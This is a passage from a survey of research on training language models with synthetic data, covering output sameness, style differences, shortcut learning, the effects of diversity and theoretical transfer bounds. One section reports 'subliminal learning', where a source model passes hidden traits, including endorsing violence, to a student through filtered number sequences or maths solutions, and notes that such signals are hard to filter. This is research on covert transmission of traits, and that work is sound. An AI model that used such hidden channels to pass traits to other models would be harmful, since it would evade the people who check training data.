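In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether later training makes a model's answers to the same question more similar. They used two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They had each version answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, and used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning the answers to each question were. After instruction tuning, average similarity was already above 0.7 on most questions. Preference training and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it only slightly.

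Fortier and colleagues used metaphors to test whether instruction tuning creates this sameness or brings out something already there. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples of requests and answers. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that models usually produce for them. The trained model still favoured a particular image for each of four topics, so it had apparently acquired these preferences in pretraining.

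One experiment added a single metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image then appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. A single comparison with food, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, and the model kept writing that time is a river. For the topic of time, the model began to use the food metaphor only after five to seven copies were added.

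Finally, they tested base models without any further training. When the prompt contained only a request to complete a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the same prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors compared time to a river. For OLMo 3 and Qwen3, 85% and 76% compared it to a thief. Metaphors for some other topics varied much more, and Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia appeared only 16% of the time.

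These experiments are good evidence that tuning alone does not cause the similar answers. But tuning still matters, because the base model gave varied answers to the plain prompt, while a tuned model behaves like an assistant by default. Tuning may make an existing tendency more consistent. The experiments also concern ideas rather than grammar, and Fortier and colleagues chose questions already known to produce similar answers.

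Shaib and colleagues examined versions of OLMo saved during pretraining. The first, saved after only 4 billion tokens, already predicted grammatical templates more easily than other word sequences. About three quarters of the templates in model-written text also occurred in the pretraining data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. The models apparently learned the most common patterns early and then used them more than people do.

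Shared prompts make synthetic text even more uniform. A synthetic dataset often comes from one model following almost the same instruction thousands of times, while a human dataset comes from people writing for their own reasons and in their own styles. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo the prompts behind Cosmopedia, a large synthetic dataset of textbook passages, blog posts and stories. A common template appeared in 99.1% of the resulting texts, compared with 82.6% when OLMo continued snippets from its pretraining data. The grammar in SimpleStories is fairly uniform even though its prompts were varied.

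Fortier and colleagues doubt that changes after pretraining can remove the sameness on their own. Bunzeck and Padovani's pilot study is more encouraging, since a modest amount of further training on real child-adult conversations changed a small model's grammar a great deal. The two results are compatible, because a single unusual metaphor among a thousand ordinary examples barely affects a model, while every example in the pilot study's training data was real speech, full of fragments and interruptions.

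## Whether simpler structure causes the loss in the trained model

Synthetic text is more uniform than human text, and students trained on it usually do worse on real data. The usual explanation for how uniformity causes this loss is that synthetic text covers only some of the patterns in human writing, so students learn cues that are good enough for those patterns but fail on the many others in real text.

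Suppose a source model puts the word "disappointing" into 95% of its negative film reviews and none of its positive ones. A student model that classifies reviews only by whether they contain this word will be right on 97.5% of a balanced set of synthetic reviews. If people use the word in 30% of their negative reviews and never in positive ones, the same student will be right on 65% of a balanced set of real reviews. Training on the synthetic reviews would do little to teach the student other cues, because this word alone predicts nearly every label.

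There is good evidence that synthetic text covers fewer patterns, but this does not show that student models rely on cues that fail on real text. A narrow dataset may contain no misleading cue, and a student may not depend on one that is there. In the data maps by Lago and colleagues, most of the synthetic classification sets were easier to learn than the human ones, which would happen if a few cues were enough to classify the text. This is only a hint of such reliance, because text can also be easy to learn when it is clear. More direct tests suggest that lack of variety accounts for some of the loss, and that other differences between synthetic and human text also matter.

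### Style differences and lost accuracy

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to link simpler structure to the loss in the trained model in *Under the Surface*. They first compared how people and language models organise a text. A parser divided each text into short units, roughly clauses, and joined them in a tree. Each link had a label, such as "elaboration" where one part adds detail to another. They then counted small recurring pieces of these trees, called motifs, and adjusted the counts for tree size.

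They did this for Yelp reviews, posts from a debating forum and news articles. The motifs differed clearly between these kinds of writing in human texts, but less so in the models' texts. In the Yelp reviews, for example, people more often put events in time order and passed judgment, while models gave more general background about the place.

In the second comparison, Das and colleagues studied style by running classifiers for formality, emotion, irony and metaphor on social media posts by people and by GPT-4. GPT-4 had been given a human post with its label and had written a similar one for the same label. Its posts were more formal and more metaphorical than the human posts it was given. One person's post began "Guysss please sponsor me" and asked for money for a climb of Mount Snowdon. GPT-4's version announced a 50-mile cycle ride and ended "Please consider sponsoring me!" GPT-4 also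 expressed joy in positive posts much more often than people did, and it expressed less anger in posts about power.

Das and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers to recognise the social character of a post, such as fun, power or conflict. On human posts, the classifier trained on GPT-4's text scored up to 0.2 lower in F1 than the one trained on human text, but on some labels it scored no lower. For each label, they counted how many pairs of posts differed on each of the five style attributes that most separated human posts from GPT-4's. On four of the five, labels with more style differences tended to have larger losses in F1, with correlations of 0.75 for joy, 0.76 for a neutral tone, 0.80 for metaphor and 0.81 for sadness.

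These correlations are weak evidence of a cause. Each label supplies only one data point, so the estimates are very uncertain. With ten labels, an observed correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.23 to 0.94. The four results are not independent either, because joy, sadness and neutrality come from the same emotion classifier, and a post that turns from neutral to joyful counts as a difference on two attributes. GPT-4 may also represent some of the labels poorly, which would make its posts both odd in style and wrongly labelled.

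The correlations also concern emotion and metaphor, not how texts are organised. Das and colleagues did not test whether student models lose more performance where discourse patterns are less varied. They call their findings preliminary and ask for a larger study.

Another of their experiments suggests a cause unrelated to structure, namely errors in the training data. They checked several sets of model-written instructions and answers by hand and found errors in close to half of the examples in two of the sets. When they put wrong answers into a human-written set, the student model trained on it did worse. Students trained on model-written sets also did worse, and made up more facts, than those trained on human-written sets of the same size. Wrong solutions did little harm to the student models that Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics, but a student is unlikely to learn a correct fact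 from a wrong answer.

### A test of a known shortcut

A stricter test is to choose a cue in advance and check whether training on synthetic data makes a student rely on it more. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) did this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* for natural language inference, in which the student classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

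Models trained on MultiNLI, the usual human-written dataset, are known to learn a shortcut. They answer "implies" when every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, because that is usually the right answer in MultiNLI. The shortcut fails on a pair such as "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs that expose this shortcut and two similar ones. Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to strengthen the shortcut, so students would do better on MultiNLI and worse on HANS.

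Zhang and Pavlick trained their source model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on MultiNLI to write a pair of sentences for a given label. They prepared six students of the same model and size using between 0 and 391,722 human examples, then trained each further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 new ones. The new examples came from MultiNLI itself, a random sample of the synthetic data, or a deliberately biased sample in which the words overlapped completely in every "implies" example and in no others.

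With ordinary synthetic data, the expected pattern appeared clearly only in the student that started with 20,000 human examples. The student that started with all the human data also lost a good deal on HANS, but its score fluctuated instead of falling steadily. Adding human data usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than adding synthetic data. The biased sample had a much stronger effect, and accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

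The frequency of the cue in each dataset helps to explain the difference. The table shows the percentage of examples with complete word overlap.

| Label | Human data (%) | Synthetic data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Implies | 1.64 | 3.85 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Contradicts | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the human data, which fits the idea that synthetic data is less varied. But it was more common under every label, so it predicted the label only slightly better. Of the examples with complete overlap, about 90% had the label "implies" in the human data and 92% in the synthetic data. In the biased sample, this share was 100%, and every "implies" example had complete overlap.

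So a student model will adopt a cue that its training data makes reliable, and will then fail where the cue does not hold. Less variety creates such a cue only if the text also ties some feature to a label more closely than human text does. Human-written datasets also contain such cues, and MultiNLI had its shortcut before language models wrote training data.

The experiment's design somewhat favored synthetic data. The source model had trained on almost 400,000 human examples of the task, so its output was probably closer to MultiNLI than anything a chatbot would write from a short description. Five of the six student models had also trained on human examples first. Zhang and Pavlick tested a shortcut already known from human data, but synthetic text may have its own cues, such as a chatbot's stock phrases, and nobody has built a test set for those.

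### Variety and performance

If lack of variety causes the loss, more varied synthetic text should produce better students. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, tested this by comparing 11 ways to enlarge a training set. Seven use a language model to write new texts, and four are older methods, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating a text into German and back. Each method added about 5,000 texts to 5,000 human ones, so the results apply to synthetic text used as a supplement to human text, not as a replacement. The student was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the seven datasets ranged from film reviews to a set of 28 emotions.

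Inoshita measured several properties of the added texts and correlated them with the student's macro-F1.

| Property of the added texts | Average correlation within a dataset | Correlation across all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (vocabulary breadth) | +0.51 | +0.11 |
| Share of texts that are unique | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| Average length in characters | −0.34 | +0.35 |
| Evenness of the labels | −0.17 | +0.72 |

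Correlations within a dataset are the useful ones, because correlations across datasets mix the effect of the method with the difficulty of the task. Methods that used a broader vocabulary tended to produce better students, but whether the texts were all distinct made no clear difference. The vocabulary result may partly reflect text length, because longer texts lower the type-token ratio and the methods that wrote them also did worse.

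One of the best methods added only copies of existing human texts. It represents the human texts of a class as points in space, picks a point between two of them, and adds a copy of the nearest human text from that class. Only about 60% of the added texts were unique. On the 28 emotions, the student scored 29.2 with these copies, 18.2 with nothing added, and between 20.3 and 25.7 with the methods in which Llama 3.1 wrote new texts.

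Inoshita concludes that it is more important for added texts to fit their class than to be diverse. When the prompt contained only a label, Llama wrote texts two to four times as long as the human ones, and on a map of meaning they formed dense clusters away from the human texts. A text that doesn't fit its class teaches the student a wrong label. This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on the maps and on the success of copying, because none of the measured properties captures how well a text fits its class. Copying also gives the student more practice on real examples, which may account for much of the improvement.

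The source model also mattered. When Inoshita replaced Llama 3.1 with Qwen3, a newer model of the same size, one method's score on the 28 emotions rose from 22.9 to 28.1, which is not significantly different from the score for copying. Inoshita still sees the method, not the model, as the bottleneck, but on the hardest dataset a better model removed most of the gap.

Correlations across methods cannot separate the effect of variety from the effects of other things that change with the method. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, came closer to isolating it by building datasets with seven levels of variety for each of two tasks. For questions about long documents, they had a language model write new questions and answers, then lowered the variety by replacing some of them with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics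 in the prompts. Each dataset had about 30,000 examples, as many as the human dataset for the task.

They measured variety as the number of different five-word sequences divided by the total number of five-word sequences. The students were GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion. They scored each student by its loss on human text, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A lower loss means the student predicts human text better.

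In the main experiment, the loss generally fell as variety rose, on both tasks. This is better evidence of a cause than any of the correlations, because the task and the way of generating text stayed the same. But students trained on the human data always had the lowest loss. Lower variety could explain this for the questions, since even the most varied synthetic set was less varied than the human one. The synthetic stories, however, could be more varied than the human stories by this measure, and students trained on them still did worse.

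Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the synthetic stories, however varied, are a different kind of text from the human ones. They estimated the distance between synthetic and human data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was about 0.01 or less for the questions and between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories. The synthetic story endings also differed in length from the human ones. This shift could well explain why synthetic stories never matched human ones. It does not explain the differences among the synthetic sets, because the most varied stories were the furthest from the human data yet gave a lower loss than the least varied.

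The loss measures how well a student predicts the exact words of human stories, so a student that has learned to write good stories in another style will score badly. These experiments also tested variety of content and wording more than variety of structure, because five-word sequences are a poor measure of grammar.

More variety did not help every student either. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with different amounts of data, GPT-2 got worse as variety increased, while the 1-billion-parameter Llama improved at first, then declined. They suggest that GPT-2 already struggles with long documents and that varied questions make the task harder. A small student may therefore benefit from some of the regularity in the data that limits a larger student.

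### Easy wording and regular text

Very small language models trained on TinyStories learned to write coherent stories, and many researchers have credited the simple, childlike language. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) argue that the stories are easy to learn because they are repetitive, whether or not they are easy to read.

To separate the two, they had Llama 3.1 write two sets of stories from almost the same prompts. One was for children and used a child's vocabulary. The other was for college-educated adults and used words from the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. They compared both with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages. The table shows the American school grade at which a typical reader could follow each text, according to the Flesch–Kincaid formula, and a language model's rating of its coherence out of 100.

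| Training data | School grade | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 2.2 | 89.5 |
| Adult stories | 9.6 | 94.4 |
| Web pages | 10.7 | 77.4 |

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained students of up to 33 million parameters from scratch, making ten passes through about a billion tokens of each kind of text. They then had the students continue openings from unused texts of the same kind. Students trained on the adult stories wrote about as coherently as those trained on the children's stories, and learned faster. Their coherence score passed 85 after the first pass, while students trained on the children's stories started lower and caught up later.

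Easy wording therefore cannot explain why small students write coherently. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that coherence depends instead on the number of different word sequences in the training data, which was far lower in both sets of stories than in the web pages. They divided the coherence of each student's output by that of its training data. The result was close to 1 for students trained on the synthetic stories and well below 1 for those trained on web pages, although the adult stories and the web pages are about equally hard to read.

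The evidence that easy wording does not cause the loss is stronger than the evidence that repetition does. The synthetic datasets have few distinct sequences and the web datasets have many, but the two groups also differ in subject, format and amount of junk. A decisive test would vary only the repetition within one kind of text.

Two other studies suggest that text that is easy to read is not necessarily easy for a model to learn. Finke and colleagues consider SimpleStories harder to learn than TinyStories because its grammar is more varied, although its language is also simple. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, had a language model rewrite human texts in shorter sentences and simpler words while keeping the content roughly the same. They trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on either the original or the simplified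 texts. After fine-tuning, the two groups did about equally well on tests of language understanding. Without fine-tuning, the simplified texts tended to help with grammar, and the originals with knowledge of the world and keeping track of people and things. Simplifying words and sentences thus does limited damage if the content is kept.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's most telling result for transfer to real text is that their students did well only on text much like their training data. Students that matched much larger models on openings from their own dataset became far less coherent on openings from another. A student trained on the adult stories did poorly even with openings from the children's stories, which the same source model had written from nearly the same prompt. The main exception was transfer between TinyStories and the new children's stories, which are almost the same kind of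 text. Many of the three- to five-word sequences in the students' output never occurred in the training data, so the students had learned to recombine the patterns of one dataset rather than just copy it.

This fits the idea that students learn regularities that work only on text like their training data. But there is no comparison with students trained on equally narrow human text. A tiny student trained only on human-written sports reports might do just as badly with the opening of a fairy tale, so the failure may come from training on a single kind of text, whoever wrote it.

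### Traits that leave no visible trace

A student can also pick up traits from its source model that no measure of vocabulary, grammar or discourse would reveal. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student could learn to prefer owls from lists of numbers. In the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the source model, GPT-4.1 nano, was told to love owls but wrote only number sequences, and a filter removed anything else. After training on 10,000 of these sequences, a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful traits passed on in the same way. A source model that sometimes endorsed violence wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only those with correct answers and no sign of harmful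 intent. The student still gave harmful answers to about 8% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless models.

The effect was strongest when source model and student started out as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small step of training such a student on any output of the source model moves its parameters towards the source model's, or at least not away from them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even skill at counting letters passed through ordinary answers to a student with the same base model, but not to one from another family. Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained it by training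 a whole model, though a much smaller one. They also found it between unrelated models, where it was usually far weaker. The risk is therefore small for a BERT classifier trained on a chatbot's reviews and larger for a chatbot trained on the output of its own earlier version.

Removing the responsible examples is difficult. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared several ways of finding them, and the most effective one required versions of the source model with other traits, which an outsider would not normally have. The signal can include a simple shift in frequencies. In some small models, Tang and colleagues kept 40 to 92% of the effect by reproducing only how often each number occurred. But to recognise such a shift, a developer must know how often the source model would have written each number without the trait, which a comparison with human text does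 not show.

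## When theory guarantees transfer and when it cannot

Some mathematical guarantees establish when a good score on synthetic text implies a good score on human text for every student model of a given kind, whereas experiments only show how particular students did on particular datasets. These guarantees depend on how much of human writing the synthetic text covers and on whether both kinds of text have the same labels.

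### Coverage and the density ratio

The real distribution, $P$, gives each possible text its probability of turning up among human reviews. The synthetic distribution, $Q$, does the same for the source model's reviews. For a text $x$, the density ratio compares the two probabilities:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A ratio of 10 means people write the text ten times as often as the source model generates it. If people write a text that the source model never generates, the ratio is infinite.

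Suppose 10% of real reviews are sarcastic but only 1% of synthetic ones are, and the reviews are otherwise alike. The ratio is 10 for sarcastic reviews and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for plain ones. A student misclassifies 2% of plain reviews and 60% of sarcastic ones, whoever wrote them. Its total error is then

$$\text{synthetic: } 0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 2.58\%, \qquad \text{real: } 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.60 = 7.8\%.$$

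The real error is three times the synthetic one, only because sarcasm is more common in the real reviews. Multiplying each part of the synthetic error by its ratio gives the real error: the 1.98 points from plain reviews become 1.8, and the 0.6 points from sarcastic reviews become 6. In general, if $e_h(x)$ is the probability that student $h$ labels $x$ wrongly,

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[w(x)\, e_h(x)\bigr].$$

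A developer who knew the ratios could use them to correct the score, or to weight the training examples.

If the source model writes no sarcastic reviews, no correction is possible. The student's error on synthetic reviews is 2% whether it gets every sarcastic review right or every one wrong, so its error on real reviews could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. More synthetic reviews of the same kind would not narrow that range.

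### When synthetic text covers every real case

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, analyse classifiers with two labels. They assume that a given text has the same probability of being positive in real and synthetic data, so the two distributions differ only in how often they produce each text. For example, a review that people would call positive 70% of the time must also have a 70% chance of a positive label in the synthetic set.

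The best possible classifier always picks the more likely label, and a student's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that classifier's. For a student trained on $n$ synthetic examples and tested on more of the same, Odunlami and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{excess error on } Q \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\varepsilon + r_n}, \qquad r_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

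Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the best student of this type falls short, however much data it has, and $r_n$ reflects random variation in the sample. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits constant factors.

If the density ratio never exceeds some number $M$, a similar bound holds on real text. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the true ones for each text. The average divergence over real text is the average over synthetic text with each text multiplied by its ratio, so it is at most $M$ times as large. A standard inequality then converts divergence into classification error, which puts $M$ under the square root:

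$$\text{excess error on } P \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{M(\varepsilon + r_n)}.$$

In the sarcasm example, $M$ is 10. Because $r_n$ shrinks only with the square root of $n$, offsetting a ratio of 10 takes a hundred times as many examples, and even this works only if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The bound describes the worst case, and far fewer examples can be enough. In a simulation by Odunlami and colleagues, the synthetic points filled a disk and the real points only a ring inside it. Students trained on synthetic points learned almost as fast as those trained on real ones, though their results varied more when the training set was small, since a small sample may contain few points in the ring. The recommendation is to use far more synthetic examples than one would real ones.

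A weaker guarantee holds when the ratio has no upper limit but very large ratios are rare enough. For example, if the average of $w(x)^2$ over synthetic text is finite, the bound still shrinks, but halving it takes 256 times as many examples instead of 16 times (again with $\varepsilon$ at zero).

### When real cases are missing

A classifier could pick the more likely label for every text that $Q$ covers and the less likely label for every text to which $Q$ gives zero probability. Its error on synthetic data would equal that of the best possible classifier, because synthetic data contains no uncovered texts. Its error on uncovered real texts would be the highest possible, because there are only two labels and it always picks the less likely one.

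Odunlami and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently flexible type of student can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on real data that the synthetic data doesn't cover, because it can imitate a classifier that behaves this way as closely as one likes. If real and synthetic data have nothing in common and perfect classification is possible, the student's error on real data can approach 100%. Even unlimited synthetic data could not distinguish this student from a good one, since both give the same answers on all of it. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training would produce a student that fails this way.

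Transfer can fail even when the two distributions are similar. Researchers often measure similarity with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which real and synthetic points alternate along a line, with every real point labeled 1 and every synthetic point labeled 0. This satisfies the shared-label assumption, because no point belongs to both sets. A student that always answers 0 is right on every synthetic point and wrong on every real one. Packing the points closer together makes the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily small without changing these errors.

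Ben-David and colleagues also prove that without labelled real examples, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed, even when the labels are shared, the distance between the distributions is small, and unlabelled real examples are available.

### A guarantee for smooth classifiers

In the alternating example, the correct label changes abruptly between neighbouring points. A Lipschitz condition rules this out by limiting how much a function can change per unit of distance. Odunlami and colleagues apply this condition to the log-odds of a positive label, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of a negative label. The log-odds are above zero when the positive label is more likely and below zero when the negative label is.

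Let $f(x)$ be the student's log-odds and $f^*(x)$ the true ones, and suppose they change by at most $L$ and $L^*$ per unit of distance. The theorem also requires both labels to have at least some small probability everywhere. Around each point of the synthetic distribution where the student picks the right label, draw a ball with radius

$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}.$$

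Neither function can reach zero inside the ball, so neither changes sign there, and the student is still right. For example, if the student's log-odds are 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, its answer cannot change within a distance of 1.5. If the true log-odds are 2 and can change by at most 1 per unit, the correct answer cannot change within a distance of 2. The radius is the smaller distance, 1.5. The student's excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real example lies outside all the balls.

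This guarantee holds even when the synthetic distribution contains none of the real examples, as long as they lie close enough to it. Under slightly different smoothness conditions, Odunlami and colleagues also derive a bound that shrinks with the Wasserstein distance. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also assumes smooth students when it uses this distance to calculate the best ratio of synthetic to real examples. However, a smoother student can be less able to fit the true labels, and a developer cannot calculate the radii without knowing how quickly the true log-odds change.

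### Generated cats and bears

Odunlami and colleagues studied how far real and synthetic data overlap in practice, using 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A vision-language model described each photograph, and image generators made new images from the descriptions. Three generators recreated the whole set and a fourth recreated 1,000 images, giving 32,200 synthetic images in total.

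A neural network could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, although many of the generated images looked real to people. This matters because two distributions are completely separate exactly when some classifier can tell them apart without error.

The researchers then deliberately trained a bad classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with inverted labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on generated images. But this result adds less than it seems to, because a network that can recognise generated images only has to invert its answers for all other images. It may recognise generated images by faint traces of the generator that have nothing to do with cats or bears.

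Ordinary training gave a more encouraging result. Odunlami and colleagues trained networks of 90 designs on generated images alone. Networks that made more errors on generated images tended to make more on photographs, and for one generator, Qwen-Image, error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on photographs. Neural networks evidently tend to learn rules that carry over to similar data, though nobody has a full explanation. The correlation helps a developer choose between networks, but it does not show that the gap between accuracy on generated images and on photographs is small. Every network could be 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs, and the correlation would be just as strong.

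### From images to text

The theorems also apply to text, but Odunlami and colleagues did not test them on it. One difference is that a language model gives every next word some probability, so in principle it can write any text and every density ratio is finite. Top-$k$ sampling and strict filters remove this guarantee by making some texts impossible.

Even without them, the ratios can be enormous. If people are on average twice as likely as the source model to choose each word of a particular 100-word review, the ratio for that review is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and no realistic training set could make up for it. Ben-David and colleagues likewise note that learning would still fail in their own examples if the training distribution gave the missing points a very small probability. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing coverage as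 typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning, and text is high-dimensional.

The Lipschitz condition is also harder to justify for text. Replacing "always" with "never" can reverse the meaning of a review, and a sarcastic review may use the same words as a sincere one. If nearby texts can have opposite labels, $L^*$ is very large and the balls become very small.

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, while the 90 image networks started from scratch. A pretrained student may have learned something about sarcasm during pretraining, even if its synthetic training set contains none. The theorems don't account for pretraining, which probably makes the worst case even less likely.

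Scores on synthetic data can still rank text classifiers in the wrong order, as they did for logistic regression and keyword search in Mitra and colleagues' study of parole and probation notes.

### Missing cases and wrong labels

So far, synthetic and real text have been labeled the same way, but in practice synthetic labels often differ from real ones. Suppose the source model now writes as much sarcasm as people do, but consistently mislabels 40% of it, for instance by marking every deadpan review as positive. A student that learns these labels perfectly will misclassify 40% of real sarcastic reviews. Better coverage has reduced the real error due to sarcasm from 6 points to 4, and the remaining 4 come from wrong labels. A test on synthetic data would not reveal these errors, because its labels contain the same mistakes.

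Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, work out this trade-off for linear models trained on real and synthetic data together. They treat each direction in the space of features separately. One direction might roughly correspond to how sarcastic a review is. Let $\mu$ be the amount of synthetic information in a direction relative to the real information there. Under simplifying assumptions, adding the synthetic data reduces the expected error by an amount proportional to

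$$\sigma^2\frac{\mu}{1+\mu} \;-\; \tau^2\frac{\mu}{(1+\mu)^2} \;-\; \eta^2\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the benefit of better coverage, where $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in the real labels. The second is the harm from extra random noise in the synthetic labels, $\tau^2$, and the third is the harm from systematic mistakes of size $\eta$. The table gives the total for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0$.

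| Systematic error, $\eta^2$ | A third as much synthetic as real information | Equal amounts | Four times as much synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.48 |

More synthetic data always helps if it has no systematic error, but when that error is large, a little synthetic data helps and a lot does harm. Random errors, by contrast, increasingly cancel out as the number of examples grows. This may partly explain why Ye and colleagues got a better student model from varied reviews with many wrong labels than from repetitive reviews with few.

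The formula assumes that the real data contains at least some information in every direction. Ba and colleagues prove that where it contains none, systematic error in the synthetic labels cannot be detected from those labels alone. For example, if every sarcastic review in the data is synthetic and labelled positive, only labelled real examples can show whether sarcastic reviews really are positive or the source model mislabels them.

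The type of student matters too. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) bounds the absolute size of the transfer gap with three parts: how closely the synthetic inputs resemble real ones, how well the synthetic labels follow the true relationship, and whether the student can represent that relationship. The paper shows that if the student can represent the relationship, the gap can close even when synthetic and real inputs are distributed differently. For example, if a straight line separates the two classes, a student that can only draw straight lines may find the right one even when the synthetic points are in unusual places.

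Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why synthetic data often works well with flexible models such as neural networks, which can represent almost any relationship. The theorem on missing cases is a reason for caution, because a flexible network can also represent many wrong rules that fit the synthetic data as well as the right one does. Which rule it ends up with depends on how it learns.

### The Ben-David bound

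Long before language models wrote training sets, researchers in domain adaptation studied what happens when training and test data come from different sources. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, first bound a student's real error by adding three quantities:

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_Q(h) + d_1(P,Q) + \text{label disagreement}.$$

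The distance $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of texts. In the original sarcasm example, that difference is 9 percentage points, so the bound is 2.58% + 18%, or about 20.6%. The true error is much lower, at 7.8%. If real and synthetic labels differed on 5% of texts, the bound would be 5 points higher.

This distance is hard to estimate from samples, and it includes differences that may not affect any student of the type in use. The second bound therefore considers only a chosen class of students, $H$. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

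$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_Q(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

Any two students disagree at some rate on real text and at some rate on synthetic text. The distance $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair in the class. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of real and synthetic error that any single student can achieve.

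To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the student with that lowest total. The real error of $h$ is at most the real error of $h^*$ plus the share of real texts on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding share of synthetic texts by at most half the distance. On synthetic texts, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

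Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. At 2, half the distance is 100%, so the bound is useless. The nearly perfect separation of photographs and generated images would put the distance between them close to 2, but the networks' errors on the two were still related.

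The distance between training and test data can help predict errors even when the bound is too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on human-written Amazon reviews of products such as books and kitchenware, then tested them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the distance alone put the bound on the error rate above 50%, so it did not guarantee better results than guessing. But the more distant the training reviews were, the more errors the classifiers made on clothing. A developer could use the same method to measure how far several synthetic datasets are from unlabelled human text.

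A small distance does not rule out a high $\lambda$, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled real data. In the example with alternating points, if students can only split the line at one place, the distance is small, but $\lambda$ is close to 1 because no single split works for both sets. If students are flexible, $\lambda$ is small because one of them can be right on both sets. But the distance is as large as possible, because another student can agree with that one on every synthetic point and disagree with it on every real one.

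For the same reason, making real and synthetic data look alike does not guarantee transfer. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which a student has low training error and its features have the same distribution in the training data and the new data, yet it fails on the new data. This can happen when the features of each class differ between the two datasets. For example, "masterpiece" might be equally common in human and synthetic reviews, but only people use it to mock a bad film.

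*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) later extends this approach to large language models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Its bound depends on the training loss, the distance between the training and test data, the amount and proportions of the training data, and a property of the network before training.

### What the source model adds

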